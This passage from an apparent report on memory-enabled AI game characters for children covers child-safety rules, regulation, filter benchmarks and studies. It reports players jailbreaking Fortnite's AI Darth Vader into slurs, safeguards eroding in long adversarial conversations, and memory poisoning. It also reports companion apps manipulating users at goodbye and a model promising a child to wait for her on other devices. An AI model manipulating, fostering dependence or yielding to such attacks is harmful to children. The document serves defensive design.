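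UNICEF takes a similar approach in its *Guidance on AI and children*, which calls for AI to support children's development and wellbeing and added material on AI companions in its third edition. *When AI becomes a friend* (2026), also from UNICEF, compares how six jurisdictions regulate chatbots and companions, and sets priorities for safeguards and oversight. The charity 5Rights Foundation (2026) hosts a statement on AI and children that cites research on persuasive design. Dreyer recommends the charity's earlier design code, along with UNICEF's guidance, as a model for assessing a chatbot's effects on children's rights before the chatbot goes on sale. These sources all concern AI in general, so anyone arguing for memory in children's games has to extrapolate from them.

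### The evidence that children benefit

The experts at the German round table described several benefits. Some children would rather take a problem to an AI first, because it doesn't judge them and they fear a person might not take them seriously. Some use the conversation to sort out their thoughts before talking to someone. One participant described an adult who had lost both parents and had a chatbot reconstruct their life story from documents, photographs and letters, which greatly helped the adult grieve.

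That case is the closest to the girl and her dog, but it involved an adult, a deliberate project and no fictional character. BzKJ cites no controlled study of benefits and gives no figure for how many children benefit.

BzKJ cites a Common Sense Media survey of 1,060 US teenagers, in which 80% spent more time with real friends than with AI companions, 13% spent the same amount and 6% less. This suggests that companion apps haven't replaced most teenagers' friends, though it doesn't show that the apps did them any good. BzKJ also reports that the percentage of users who develop problems is usually in single digits. If it were 3%, a game with 100,000 young players would have 3,000 who develop problems.

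The best evidence from games is KRAFTON's account of playtesters who liked Ella better because she remembered their rifle. KRAFTON had a product to promote, reported no comparison with a version without memory, and didn't say that any of the testers were children.

A better study would randomly assign children to a blacksmith who forgets them, one who remembers only their iron order, or one who also remembers the dog. It would compare how much they enjoyed the game, how long they played and how hard they found it to stop. The comparison between the last two versions would matter most, because nearly everything supporters say about continuity already applies to a blacksmith who remembers only the order. The case for letting him remember the dog depends on a further benefit that nobody has measured.

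### Eight rules for what the character says

The table shows how the main rules would work for the blacksmith. The lines are invented.

| Rule | Passes | Fails |
|---|---|---|
| Says it is an AI, even when asked in character | "I'm a computer character, and an AI writes my words. Now, about that sword." | "Of course I'm real. Feel these calluses." |
| No romance or sexual talk | "I'm here to make swords. What will it be?" | Any line in which he flirts, even as part of the story |
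| No claim to suffer when the player leaves | "Safe travels. The sword will keep." | "It's so lonely when you go. Can't you stay?" |
| No request for secrecy | "Don't tell the bandits where the mine is." | "Don't tell your mother what we talk about." |
| No selling | "That sword costs five bars of iron." | "A silver hammer would cheer you up. It's only $4.99." |
| No professional advice | "I can mend a blade, but ask a doctor about that wrist." | "It's only a sprain. You don't need a doctor." |
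| A fixed route to human help | The game pauses and shows a prewritten message with a crisis line | "You don't need anyone else. Tell me everything." |
| An honest ending when the service closes | "This game closes on Friday. I'm a computer character, so it won't hurt me." | "They'll kill me on Friday unless you keep playing." |

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, requires organisations that serve minors to tell users that they are dealing with an AI. A notice on the loading screen would satisfy that wording, but a child may ask the blacksmith character three weeks later whether he is human, and a model instructed to stay in role may say that he is. The answer matters to children in trouble. Counselling services told the German round table that some people who contact them check that they have reached a real person. The persona prompt should let the character step out of the story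 for a sentence to say that he is an AI.

OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) lists romantic or sexualised roleplay among the subjects that call for extra care when ChatGPT talks to users aged 13 to 17. According to ContentGrip's *OpenAI just added rules for how ChatGPT talks to teens*, the rules exclude first-person romantic roleplay even in fictional or historical scenarios. Without that last restriction, a game could excuse almost anything as fiction. The limit should be at least as strict for a ten-year-old.

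The German experts go further than the table's rule on suffering, suggesting that chatbots avoid simulating emotional reactions at all so that children are less likely to form one-sided attachments to them. Taken literally, that would stop the blacksmith from saying he is sorry about the dog. A more workable limit would let him respond to the player's feelings but never claim feelings that she has to look after. A reviewer can test this by logging off a hundred times and reading his goodbyes.

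Design rules should forbid secrets kept from real people but allow secrets kept from other characters. OpenAI's principles address cases where a teenager asks the model to keep quiet about unsafe behaviour, and it would make little sense to be careful about that while letting a character propose keeping secrets from real people. But games are full of secrets, and a filter that blocked every "don't tell" would ruin many quests.

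If the game sells a silver hammer for real money, an ordinary shop menu can offer it, so the blacksmith never has to mention it. BzKJ suggests that companies consider subscriptions and other sources of income that depend less on how long children stay.

Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2026) warn against relying on Google's models for medical, mental health, legal or financial advice. A blacksmith character should not give such advice, and can refuse in character without harming the game.

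**Human help.** According to BzKJ, chatbots usually recognise a direct mention of a crisis early in a conversation but become much less reliable as it goes on. A separate filter that checks each message as it arrives, like the one described above for California, would avoid some of that decline. It would do less for a child who only hints at her trouble over several visits. A filter that used hints from earlier visits might do better, but the game would have to store some of the most sensitive things she says, and nobody has shown that such a filter would work.

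The rule about endings doesn't come from any published source named here, but it follows from the rules on honesty and suffering. Services do close. Ella's mode, for example, lasted two weeks. A child who has talked to a character for a year should learn the closing date from a plain notice, and the character shouldn't plead for its own life.

Some of the German proposals can't be written as lines for a character. These include time limits, clear stopping points, tools for parents and a ban on training AI on children's conversations.

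### What the model suppliers require

A studio that pays to use a large AI company's language model must also accept that company's terms, which can determine, before any law does, whether its characters may remember players who are minors.

Google's terms are the strictest. The current version, in effect since March 23, 2026, bars developers from using the Gemini API, which connects their software to Google's models, in anything that is "directed towards or is likely to be accessed by" people under 18. A children's game therefore couldn't use the API for the blacksmith, even if he remembered nothing. The words "likely to be accessed" could also exclude games made for adults that attract many teenagers. The terms don't govern direct use of Google's separate cloud platform, so a studio using that platform would have to check a different contract.

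OpenAI allows its models in products for minors. Its *Under 18 API Guidance* asks developers to take reasonable steps, such as explaining the AI in words suited to the user's age, filtering sensitive content, and having a way to escalate high-risk conversations. It also recommends OpenAI's newest flagship models. These may be too slow for live play, as were the cloud models KRAFTON tried for Ella.

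OpenAI requires developers to set up "zero data retention" before they process personal data of children under 13. Under this arrangement, OpenAI doesn't keep the data that passes through its API. A game studio could still save "The player's dog has died" in its own database and send it back to the model in a later session, subject to privacy law.

Anthropic leaves more to the developer. Its *Child safety guidance for developers* makes developers responsible for safeguards against the sexual exploitation of children in their own products. Anthropic suggests age verification, filtering and monitoring, and may supply a child-safety prompt. Both companies can audit developers and cut off those who keep breaking the rules, although Anthropic may first ask a developer to add the safeguards.

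Neither OpenAI's guidance nor Anthropic's guidelines contain a rule about characters that remember a child between visits. A studio that downloads a freely available model and runs it on the player's computer may have no supplier checking on it.

### Laws about conduct in the EU, the UK and China

Since February 2, 2025, Article 5(1)(b) of the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age. The ban covers a system only if its aim or effect is to materially distort someone's behaviour in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The Act applies to companies based anywhere if players in the EU use their AI.

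Belitz and Hembt think that a system that tracks a player's frustration to time a targeted offer could be illegal under the Act's ban on manipulation. By the same reasoning, a studio would take a serious risk if its blacksmith told the girl that her dog would have wanted her to buy a silver hammer. But the ban applies only when the harm is significant. Several hundred dollars of spending over a month might count, but a single $4.99 purchase probably wouldn't, whereas the rule against selling would stop even the first purchase.

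The Act's disclosure duty, in Article 50, has applied since August 2, 2026. Providers must design AI systems that talk to people so that users know they are dealing with an AI, unless this would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. A studio could claim this exception for an AI village blacksmith, but its case is weaker in an online game where players also meet real people in the village and hear them through the same headset, and weaker still if the players are ten years old.

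Dreyer, writing in Weßel and von Gross, criticises the EU AI Act for classifying AI by its purpose, which leaves out risks that arise from a relationship, and for letting providers make most of the assessments themselves. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to give minors a high level of privacy, safety and security, and the European Commission's non-binding guidelines advise limits on features such as streaks. This law applies to platforms that carry other people's content, so it fits Roblox, where users make the games, better than it fits a character in a studio's own game.

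The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 applies mainly to search engines and to services where users see other users' content. If children are likely to use such a service, its provider must protect them from harmful material, including content that encourages suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. An AI blacksmith that one Roblox user builds and others talk to would plausibly fall under the Act. A studio's own character in a single-player game fits the Act's wording poorly because no other user is involved. In either case, the Act's duties to children mainly concern harmful content, and a character saying "It's so lonely when you go" would probably not count.

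China's rules come closer to regulating the relationship itself. The Interim Measures on human-like AI services took effect on July 15, 2026, after a consultation that began on December 27, 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert. Five government agencies issued them, according to Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026). Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) explains that they cover AI that simulates a human personality and way of communicating to provide ongoing emotional interaction. Providers must carry out safety assessments and take measures against addiction, and the rules name emotional dependency as a risk.

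Xinhua's *China regulates AI human-like interaction services to protect minors* (2026) reports that such services must not generate content for minors that could encourage unsafe behaviour, trigger extreme emotional responses or promote harmful habits. An intense enough plea from the blacksmith not to log off might break the rule on extreme emotional responses.

Whether the blacksmith is covered depends on what he does. It is hard to call it ongoing emotional interaction if he remembers only the order for a sword, but much easier if he asks about the girl's feelings every week. The train conductor who comforts players in Honkai: Star Rail (Pom-Pom in the English version, Pam in Chinese) seems more likely to be covered than either Ella or a blacksmith who talks only about his work.

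### Whether the character will obey

The main objection is that nothing forces a model to follow a rule in its persona prompt. If a developer writes "never ask the player to keep a secret", the model will usually comply, but it may not. Suppliers acknowledge this. Anthropic describes technical measures such as its child-safety prompt as "not infallible", and OpenAI presents its principles for teenagers as intended behaviour. Testing is needed to find out how reliable a character can be made, and the answer also affects age ratings.

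Supporters reply that the prompt should be only one of several layers. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) introduced policies for a separate safety model, which can check each message while the game runs. The document recommends combining these policies with other safeguards.

A second layer could block many of the replies that break a rule. As a rough example, suppose the blacksmith gives two million replies a day and breaks a rule in one out of 1,000, which makes 2,000 bad replies. A checker that catches 95% of them lets 100 through. But the violations the first model misses may be subtle ones that the checker also finds hard to detect. If it catches only half, 1,000 still reach players each day.

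The policies are prompts, so the checker can misread its instructions as well. They also cover only some of the eight rules. The six topics in the first release include romantic or violent roleplay, dangerous activities and harmful body ideals, but not guilt, secrecy or selling. The organisation everyone.ai, which advised on the policies, has written a separate one on exclusivity and overreliance, which is closer to what a studio would need for the blacksmith's goodbyes. The studio would also have to adapt the policy on violent roleplay, or the checker might flag every sword fight.

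The better reply is to enforce as many rules as possible outside the model. Ordinary code can display the AI notice, the crisis message and the closing date. The model can't complete a sale if it has no access to the shop, and it can't quote real prices it has never received, although it might make one up. If the game doesn't load the record about the dog, the blacksmith can't bring it up. The rules on romance, guilt, secrecy and advice still depend on the model and the checker, and a studio that can't keep violations of those rules rare shouldn't give the character access to what a child has confided.

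Another objection is that the blacksmith could follow all eight rules and the girl could still end up talking to him instead of her parents. Limiting the length of visits would help a little. So would Dreyer's proposal, in Weßel and von Gross, to legally require a child rights assessment before a company releases any AI that children can use, much as toys are checked for small parts. But an assessment before release can't show how one child is affected over three weeks, so somebody would also have to check what happens afterwards.

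### The blacksmith's second conversation

Suppose the game has saved all three facts from the girl's first visit: the iron, the dog and her dislike of school. She comes back the following Monday.

The blacksmith should begin with the game, for example by saying, "Your sword is ready. That was good iron you brought me." A memory system that ranks poignant records highly could easily put the dog first, so the developer can't rely on the ranking to choose what the blacksmith mentions. The simplest solution is to load only game events when the player arrives, and to keep personal records out of the prompt until she raises the subject herself.

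If she says she still misses her dog, the game can load that record, and the character can answer, "You told me about him last week. That's hard. Is there someone at home who misses him too?" This reply acknowledges what she said and directs her towards her family. If the character instead said, "Tell me everything you remember about him," he would break none of the eight rules, but he would invite a long conversation that she might otherwise have had with her mother.

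She may then ask whether he missed her. He can answer, "I'm a computer character, so I don't miss people. I did keep your sword for you." This will disappoint some children, but the alternative is to let a ten-year-old believe that someone was waiting for her.

If a young player asks the character to keep a secret and tells him she has skipped school for three days, he shouldn't promise. He could say, "I can't keep that kind of secret. Tell a grown-up you trust, today if you can." He shouldn't diagnose the reason or offer a plan for dealing with her teacher. If she says she wants to hurt herself, the game should pause the character and show a fixed message.

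When she has to go, he says, "Safe travels," and the game lets her leave without another question.

This blacksmith behaves well, but Roblox would still restrict him to adults, and New York's new law on minors would forbid him to mention last week's conversation about the dog. Without that memory, he could still say, "I'm sorry. That's hard. Is there someone at home who misses him too?" The girl would have to tell him about the dog again but would lose little else.

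## Can unscripted dialogue be held to an age rating?

Nobody can read an AI character's lines before it generates them, so a studio can only try to make unsuitable ones rare. An age rating is reliable only to the extent that the studio succeeds. In 2025, Fortnite players found some unsuitable lines within hours.

### Darth Vader in Fortnite

On May 16, 2025, Epic added a conversational Darth Vader to Fortnite. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash generated his lines, and ElevenLabs' Flash v2.5 converted them to speech in the voice of James Earl Jones, who had died the year before. Jones's family supported the project.

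Disney, which owns Star Wars, announced several precautions. Players under 13, or under their country's digital age of consent if that was higher, needed a parent's permission to talk to Vader. Epic would not store audio or transcripts, and players could report anything he said.

Players got past the filters the same day. PinkNews' *Fortnite issues fix after players make AI-powered Darth Vader use homophobic slurs* (2025) describes clips in which Vader used slurs, swore at players and made sexual references. Fortnite's social media account responded to some of the clips. In one post, it said Vader had been replying to a prompt about carcinogens and a hotfix (a quick patch to a live game) should stop him from responding that way. In another, it said a hotfix had gone out immediately and "this shouldn't happen again."

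Epic's explanation suggests that context was the problem. A word can be harmless in one conversation and a slur in another, and a filter that checks lines one at a time may not detect the difference. The case shows that the safeguards could fail, but the failure rate is unknown because the posts didn't include how many players had heard such lines or how many conversations had gone well.

On May 19, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA filed a labour complaint against Llama Productions, a company Epic owns. *SAG-AFTRA Files Unfair Labor Practice Complaint Against Epic Games* (LeBlanc, 2025) reports that the union objected to the company replacing actors' work with AI without notice, not to Vader swearing at children. When Epic later let outside developers build talking characters, its rules banned personas designed to evade its safety systems.

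The permission rule controlled which children could talk to Vader, but not what they might hear. Storing nothing did limit the damage, since a slur from one session couldn't return in the next.

### From one bad line to hundreds a day

As an illustration, suppose a studio reduces a character's failures to one reply in 100,000, where a failure is a reply that breaks the game's age rating. If 2 million players each hear 20 replies a day, the character gives 40 million replies a day, and about 400 of them break the rating.

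The risk to one player looks much smaller. A child who hears 4,000 replies in a year has about a 4% chance of hearing at least one bad one:

1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^4,000 ≈ 0.039

This formula assumes that every reply has the same, independent chance of error, which isn't true in practice. Players copy each other, so once a clip shows how to make Vader swear, thousands can try it, and an error rate measured the day before may be much too low. The risk also varies between children, since a girl who only asks about iron may never come near a forbidden subject, while an unhappy one may raise it on every visit. Within a conversation, the model's earlier replies stay in the prompt, so one bad reply can make the next more likely.

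If bad replies came in runs of ten, the child's chance of getting any in a year would fall to about 0.4%, but a child who got one would get all ten. The average would still be one bad reply in 100,000, so a rating body that saw only the average couldn't tell whether 400 children had each heard a swear word or 40 had each had a long, disturbing conversation.

### What Roblox's filter catches

A filter can remove many bad replies before players get them. Roblox has published the design and scores of one, Roblox Guard 1.0, in *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models* (Nandwana, Lim and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained a small, freely available language model from Meta to judge text. The filter takes a set of rules, the user's message and, optionally, the AI's reply, and decides whether the text breaks a rule. Because the operator supplies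 the rules with the text, it can change them without retraining the filter, for example to allow talk of dating in a game for adults and block it in one for children.

Roblox trained the filter on about 384,000 examples, many from public collections. To make the rest, it gave its policies to one language model, which generated ways to break them. Three other models generated replies, and further models labelled the results.

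The scores are F1 scores, which combine the share of bad texts the filter catches with the share of flagged texts that are really bad. A perfect filter scores 100%. On seven sets of user messages, Roblox Guard scored between 70.3% and 100%. The table shows its scores on six sets of AI replies, which matter more for judging what a character says.

| Test set | Roblox Guard 1.0 | Best of six other models |
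|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 87.3% | 86.4% |
| Aegis 2.0 | 86.0% | 87.6% |
| HarmBench | 85.7% | 86.4% |
| WildGuard | 80.6% | 80.1% |
| SafeRLHF | 69.9% | 68.7% |
| Roblox's own test | 79.6% | 66.3% |

Roblox's own test contains 2,872 exchanges. Staff wrote attacks on a language model, and policy experts labelled its replies. Some well-known filters did very badly on it, including Llama Guard 3, which scored 3.5%. A version of Roblox's filter trained only on public data, without the invented examples, also did badly, scoring 20.3%. A studio that buys a general filter and never tests it against its own rules may have much less protection than it thinks.

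If the filter misses as many bad replies as it wrongly blocks good ones, 79.6% would mean that it catches about 710 of the test's 892 bad replies and misses 182. It would also block 182 of the 1,980 acceptable replies, or 9%. Ordinary talk about swords is easier to judge than a deliberate attack, so both error rates would probably be lower in a game. Still, if a filter catches 80% of bad replies and players are to see at most one per 100,000 replies, the model can produce at most one per 20,000.

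Each check took about 0.87 seconds. Checking the player's question and then the character's answer would add nearly two seconds to a wait that can already be long.

Roblox's 25 rule categories include sexual content, self-harm and the sharing of personal information. None is named for guilt or emotional dependence, so a character's line such as "It's so lonely when you go" might well be allowed.

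### Tests with simulated children

The following tests were of companion apps, general chatbots or the models behind them, not characters in released games, so their results apply only indirectly to the blacksmith.

In September 2025, testers from jugendschutz.net, Germany's publicly funded centre for protecting minors online, talked to about 60 bots on the companion services Character.AI, Talkie and FlowGPT. *Charakter-Bots* (2026), the centre's report, says that when testers posed as children, some bots refused sexual talk as soon as they were told the user's age, while others continued even after the testers repeated it. In tests with bots that played minors, the filters often worked at first, but subtler wording or a longer conversation got past them on all three services. The testers were looking for weak points, and the report gives no failure rate.

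Google's app store gave Character.AI an age rating of 12, while Apple's gave it 18+. Character.AI has since raised its minimum age for chats with characters to 18.

KORA's *We Evaluated the AI Apps Kids Use Most* reports a test of 11 apps through their normal user interfaces, with one language model playing a child aged 10 to 12 or 13 to 17 and another grading the conversations. Of 1,144 conversations, 47% failed. Ten of the 11 apps let a simulated child give her name, address and daily school schedule without warning her, which would be especially worrying in a game that saves what players say.

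KORA also carried out 22 checks of each app's sign-up, settings and policies, and the apps looked safer on these checks than in their conversations. Rating bodies that rely on developers' questionnaires may therefore underestimate the risks in conversation.

KORA had earlier tested 32 models directly. Herlin's *We Tested 32 AI Models for Child Safety* reports that the average model failed in nearly half of the scenarios, but scores rose by 26 points when the model was told it was talking to a child of a given age. A studio can include the player's age in the persona prompt with one sentence. The models that most often suggested involving a parent or another trusted adult tended to score best overall. The grading may explain part of that link, since a grader who expects such a suggestion will mark down replies without one.

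The most detailed evidence is about teenagers and comes from *SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which tested 18 chatbots in 32,555 simulated conversations. Clinicians wrote the 106 basic situations and helped develop 22 criteria for a safe response. Overall, the chatbots failed 43.3% of the time. When they were instructed that the user was 13 to 17 and that safety came first, the rate fell to 24.9%. With these instructions, failure rates ranged from 7.5% for Muse Spark 1.3 to 43.6% for Gemini 3.6 Flash.

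The instructions worked much better for some problems than for others. Failures on emotional dependence fell from 54% to 15%, and failures on romantic or sexual boundaries fell from 26% to 5%. But the chatbots still failed to respond properly to indirect signs of suicide risk 52% of the time. A chatbot that failed in any version of a situation counted as failing it, so these percentages are higher than the share of individual replies that went wrong.

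Another test found a similar weakness in a model that did very well overall. *CAREBench* (Krishna-Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2026) gave seven models 500 single prompts, many from people trying to use AI to harm children. Failure rates ranged from 2.3% for Claude Fable 5 to 58% for GPT-5.4. But on prompts in which a child relied on the AI emotionally, Claude Fable 5 failed 17% of the time. Another model, Kimi K2, failed when a child whose parents had taken away her phone asked it to stay with her. It promised to be waiting on any device she could reach.

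Models can also point a child to the wrong person. *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (Arif, Borah and Mihalcea, 2026) examined 65 replies to questions in which a parent or relative might be harming a child aged 7 to 11. About a quarter recommended a parent or family member without any qualification, and only 31% clearly suggested an adult who wasn't involved. A blacksmith character who always says "tell someone at home" would make the same mistake, so he should mention a teacher or another trusted adult when someone at home may be harming the child.

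Evidence about toys is thinner. Apgard AI's *YouthSafe Bench #1* tests how the filters behind AI toys handle dangerous advice to children aged 3 to 11. The toy failures cited in California's debate are individual examples, so they don't show how common such failures are.

The testers chose risky subjects, so these percentages are not the chance that a random line in a game will be unsuitable. As a rough conversion, suppose one remark in 10,000 raises such a subject and the model mishandles a quarter of those. One reply in 40,000 would then go wrong, or 1,000 a day in the game with 2 million players.

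Many of those replies wouldn't affect an age rating under current rules. If a girl hints that she doesn't want to be alive and the blacksmith cheerfully changes the subject, his line contains nothing a rater would normally object to.

### Safeguards in long conversations

A child who visits a blacksmith character for three weeks will exchange far more lines with it than most tests include. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have acknowledged that it is hard to keep a model safe throughout a conversation. OpenAI found that its safeguards got worse as conversations went on.

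In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, Salmani and Lewis (2026) had a simulated user repeatedly press three freely available models for harmful information. The share of safe replies fell from 85–100% at the first reply to 15–44% at the fifty-first. Few children are that persistent, but players trying to make Vader swear may be.

The simulated children in the test by Arif and colleagues behaved more like ordinary players, asking innocent follow-up questions that gradually led towards unsuitable explanations. Over five turns, many models' replies got worse, particularly those of weaker models, mainly because the models refused more often and gave less emotional support. Harmful content did not generally increase. Telling the models the child's age improved their replies from the start but didn't significantly slow the decline. In a long conversation, a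 game character may therefore become less helpful and supportive before it says anything harmful.

In the tests by Mock and colleagues, chatbots without the safety instructions failed on emotional dependence 17.6 percentage points more often when the teenager turned down outside help than when the teenager accepted it. With the instructions, the difference was 1.6 points. Some models also saved their reasoning. When it showed that a model had noticed a risk but skipped a necessary step, the reason was almost always that the teenager had already refused.

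Memory could make that mistake last. If a girl says once that she doesn't want to talk to her parents, the game might save "Player does not want to involve her parents." The blacksmith would read that note before every later conversation and might never suggest talking to them again. Nobody has tested this in a game, but a developer can avoid it by never saving a child's refusal of help.

A longer memory also gives the model more text to stay consistent with. In *Conversational Non-Player Characters*, Alpi had three language models play three game characters and examined 540 answers. Larger models strayed from the character or the game world less often, but longer background descriptions made straying more common. The models are now old, and most of the errors weren't safety problems, so this is weak evidence about current games.

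### Bad records that come back

With cross-session memory, the game can save something false or harmful and give it back to the character in a later session, a kind of failure that Vader couldn't have.

The most direct measurement comes from office assistants. In *Remembering More, Risking More*, Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) gave AI assistants thousands of routine messages from an invented medical practice, an invented university office and real company mailboxes. At regular points, they froze the memory and gave the assistant the same 40 requests with and without it. They attributed a failure to memory only if the reply was unsafe with it, safe without it, and traceable to a stored record.

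Failures generally became more common as the memory filled, even though nobody was attacking the system. In the two invented offices, systems that searched widely through old records reached failure rates of about 30–50%, while a system that used only recent records usually stayed at 10–20%. The requests had already caused trouble in a trial run, so the rates would be lower in ordinary use. Most of the increase remained after the messages were shuffled, which suggests that the amount of stored material was the main cause.

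The three kinds of error they describe could all happen at the forge:

- **A record reaches the wrong person.** A brother and sister share an account, and the blacksmith asks the boy about something his sister said in confidence.
- **An old record overrides a correction.** The girl says that her family has a new puppy, but the blacksmith still asks how quiet the house is without a dog.
- **A summary adds something nobody said.** "Her dog died" and "she hates school" become "she has hated school since her dog died."

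Players can also plant bad records on purpose. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) describes research in which malicious content from ordinary interactions affected later sessions, but notes that the research doesn't show how common the problem is in real products. In a game, a player might persuade the blacksmith that a slur is her nickname. If the game saves it, the blacksmith could greet her with it every day.

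A small error rate can affect many players when bad records persist. Suppose each visit has a one-in-1,000 chance of leaving a bad record. After 200 visits, about 18% of players would have at least one. If records expired after 30 visits, about 3% would have one at any time. Repairs would also be harder, because the studio would have to find and delete the bad lines already saved as well as hotfix the model or filter.

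Al-Tawaha and colleagues also built a monitor that checks the retrieved records before the assistant replies. It caught 97–98% of the failures in the invented offices but raised many false alarms. False alarms do more harm in an office that needs the right record than in a game, where the blacksmith could do without the record and talk about swords.

### The comparison with voice chat

Defenders of AI characters can reply that children already hear worse from other players. A teammate on voice chat can use the same slurs as Vader, and can also find out where a child lives or try to meet her. ESRB and PEGI largely tolerate this.

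This argument is strong for swearing. If a game lets a 12-year-old hear strangers for an hour, one obscene reply in 100,000 from an AI blacksmith adds little to what she hears. PUBG's Ally Duo mode turned off voice chat with other people, so a child who played with Ella might have heard fewer insults than usual. A fair comparison would count unsuitable lines per hour from strangers and from the character in the same game, but no study cited here has done that.

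The comparison with voice chat is weaker in a game that has none, where the character is the only one talking. A parent who has turned off voice chat may also reasonably think she has dealt with the problem. People expect more of a character that the studio has built and put into every player's game. Strangers usually change from match to match, while an AI blacksmith is there every day and may remember what the child told him. Voice chat is therefore a fair standard for a character's bad language, but a poor one for judging whether he encourages a lonely child to depend on him.

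### What a rating body could demand

No source cited here gives a failure rate for characters in a released game. The lowest overall rates on risky subjects are 2.3% and 7.5%, from the best models in two of the benchmarks. A game's failure rate across all its replies could be thousands of times lower, but no published test shows that a character fails in no more than one in 100,000 replies.

Such a test is practical. If 300,000 independent replies contain no failure, a rating body can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below one in 100,000. Mock and colleagues ran enough conversations to produce up to 650,000 replies. Another language model could check the replies, and people could read the ones it flagged. If it wrongly flagged one reply in 1,000, a test of 300,000 replies would give them 300 to read. They should also read a random sample of the rest, since the checker will miss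 some failures.

Small studios could start earlier and more cheaply with KORA's model benchmark, which is free and, according to KORA, should take less than an hour to connect to an app. One company, Pebble, switched model suppliers partly because of the benchmark's results.

A rating body could ask for the following:

1. The test uses the finished game, with its persona prompt, filters and memory switched on, because a model's score alone doesn't show what players will hear.
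2. Simulated players are as young as the rating allows. The studio reports one failure rate for ordinary play and another for risky subjects, so that thousands of harmless lines about iron can't hide a poor response to a child in distress.
3. Some conversations run to at least 50 replies, and some players return for at least 30 visits. Testers compare the character with and without its memory.
4. The studio repeats the test whenever it changes the model, the filter or the memory system.
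5. The studio can turn off unscripted dialogue quickly and delete bad records, and it reports serious failures after release.

The acceptable failure rate should depend on the harm. One swear word in 100,000 replies seems compatible with a 12 rating, especially if the game has voice chat. The same rate for sexual replies to children would mean hundreds of incidents a day in a large game, and no rating for children should allow that. To show by testing that the rate is below one in 10 million, a studio would need about 30 million replies without a failure, which is probably too many for most. For the youngest ratings, a rating body could instead require the model to choose from lines that people have already read.

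## Does remembering a child make a character more harmful?

Memory probably makes some harms more likely, but no study has tested this directly with children and a game character. Stored facts about a user make most of the language models tested agree with that user more often, and in one study children grew closer to a robot when it remembered them. But companion apps pressure people to stay even when they have no information about them, so memory doesn't cause every problem.

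The girl who told the blacksmith about her dog could be harmed in several ways, and memory would play a different part in each. She might grow attached to him, find it hard to log off, hear him agree when he should question her, spend money on offers based on what she misses, or grieve when he is gone.

### Attachment

Children can bond with a character that doesn't remember them. Many love cartoon characters, and psychologists call this kind of one-sided bond a parasocial relationship. The best evidence on how much memory adds to these bonds comes from robots rather than games.

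*Memory-Based Personalization for Fostering a Long-Term Child-Robot Relationship* (2022) reports a study in which 46 children aged 8 to 10 met a robot five times over two months. The robot kept some continuity between sessions and tailored its conversation to each child, which held the children's interest for longer and made them feel closer to it. Memory may account for only part of this effect, since the robot combined it with tailored conversation.

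An older experiment better isolated the effect of memory. In *Persistent Memory in Repeated Child-Robot Conversations*, Leite, Pereira and Lehman had 67 children aged 4 to 10 talk to a robot four times during an hour of play. With one group, the robot remembered nothing. With another, it referred to what the child had done earlier. With a third, it also offered opinions that matched the child's and, at the end, guessed the child's favourite activity.

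All three groups ended up liking the robot about equally, with average ratings between 4.45 and 4.63 out of 5. Leite and colleagues report that liking rose most with the robot that remembered the most among children aged 7 to 10, and with the robot that forgot among younger children. But each of those two groups had the lowest score for its age after the first conversation, when the versions differed only in how the robot said goodbye. Their scores had the most room to rise, so much of the age difference may be due to chance.

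During the last conversation, children reacted happily in 36% of the key moments when the robot guessed, compared with 16% when it remembered them but had to ask. They reacted happily to the forgetful robot in 21% of these moments, which was not reliably different from either figure. How a character uses a memory may therefore matter more than whether it has one.

A child can love a blacksmith in a game as she loves a teddy bear, and that fondness is not harmful in itself. It becomes worrying if she gives up friends or sleep for him, or stops telling her parents things. Leite and colleagues didn't measure any of these effects, and an hour with a robot would have been too short to show them.

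### Reluctance to leave

The strongest evidence on leaving a conversation comes from *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025), which began with an audit of six companion apps. In 200 conversations per app, a language model played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with a companion and then said goodbye.

In five of the apps, an average of 37% of the replies were manipulative. The companion said the user was leaving too soon, hinted at something the user would miss, claimed it would suffer, or wrote as if it were holding the user back. The rate ranged from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish, which offers wellness support, gave no manipulative replies.

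The researchers used new accounts or fresh conversations so that nothing could carry over from earlier sessions. The companions therefore manipulated users without cross-session memory.

De Freitas and colleagues tested whether the tactics work by having 1,161 US adults talk to an AI companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. People who got a friendly farewell stayed another 16 seconds on average, while those who read "But before you go, I want to say one more thing" stayed another 98 seconds. Curiosity, rather than enjoyment, helped explain why they stayed. In another experiment, with 1,160 adults, the same line worked as well after 5 minutes of conversation as after 15.

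That last result doesn't show that a longer relationship makes no difference, because ten more minutes with an unfamiliar chatbot is very different from three weeks with the blacksmith. De Freitas and colleagues note that guilt usually depends on closeness, and that tactics based on guilt might work better after much longer or more intimate conversations. Memory could also let a character personalize its attempts to keep a child playing. "Before you go, I thought of something about your dog" might hold this girl longer than a generic line. The experiments didn't compare personalized lines with generic ones, and they included no minors.

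The hook is also easy to overlook. A character could use it without claiming to suffer, asking for secrecy or selling anything, so it would pass the design rules described earlier. In a further experiment, 1,137 adults each read one of six endings to an exchange. Those whose ending used the hook were no more inclined to quit the app or warn others than those who read a neutral farewell. A studio that relied on complaints might therefore take a long time to notice the problem.

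### Agreeing too much

Two research groups have tested whether memory increases sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them when it shouldn't.

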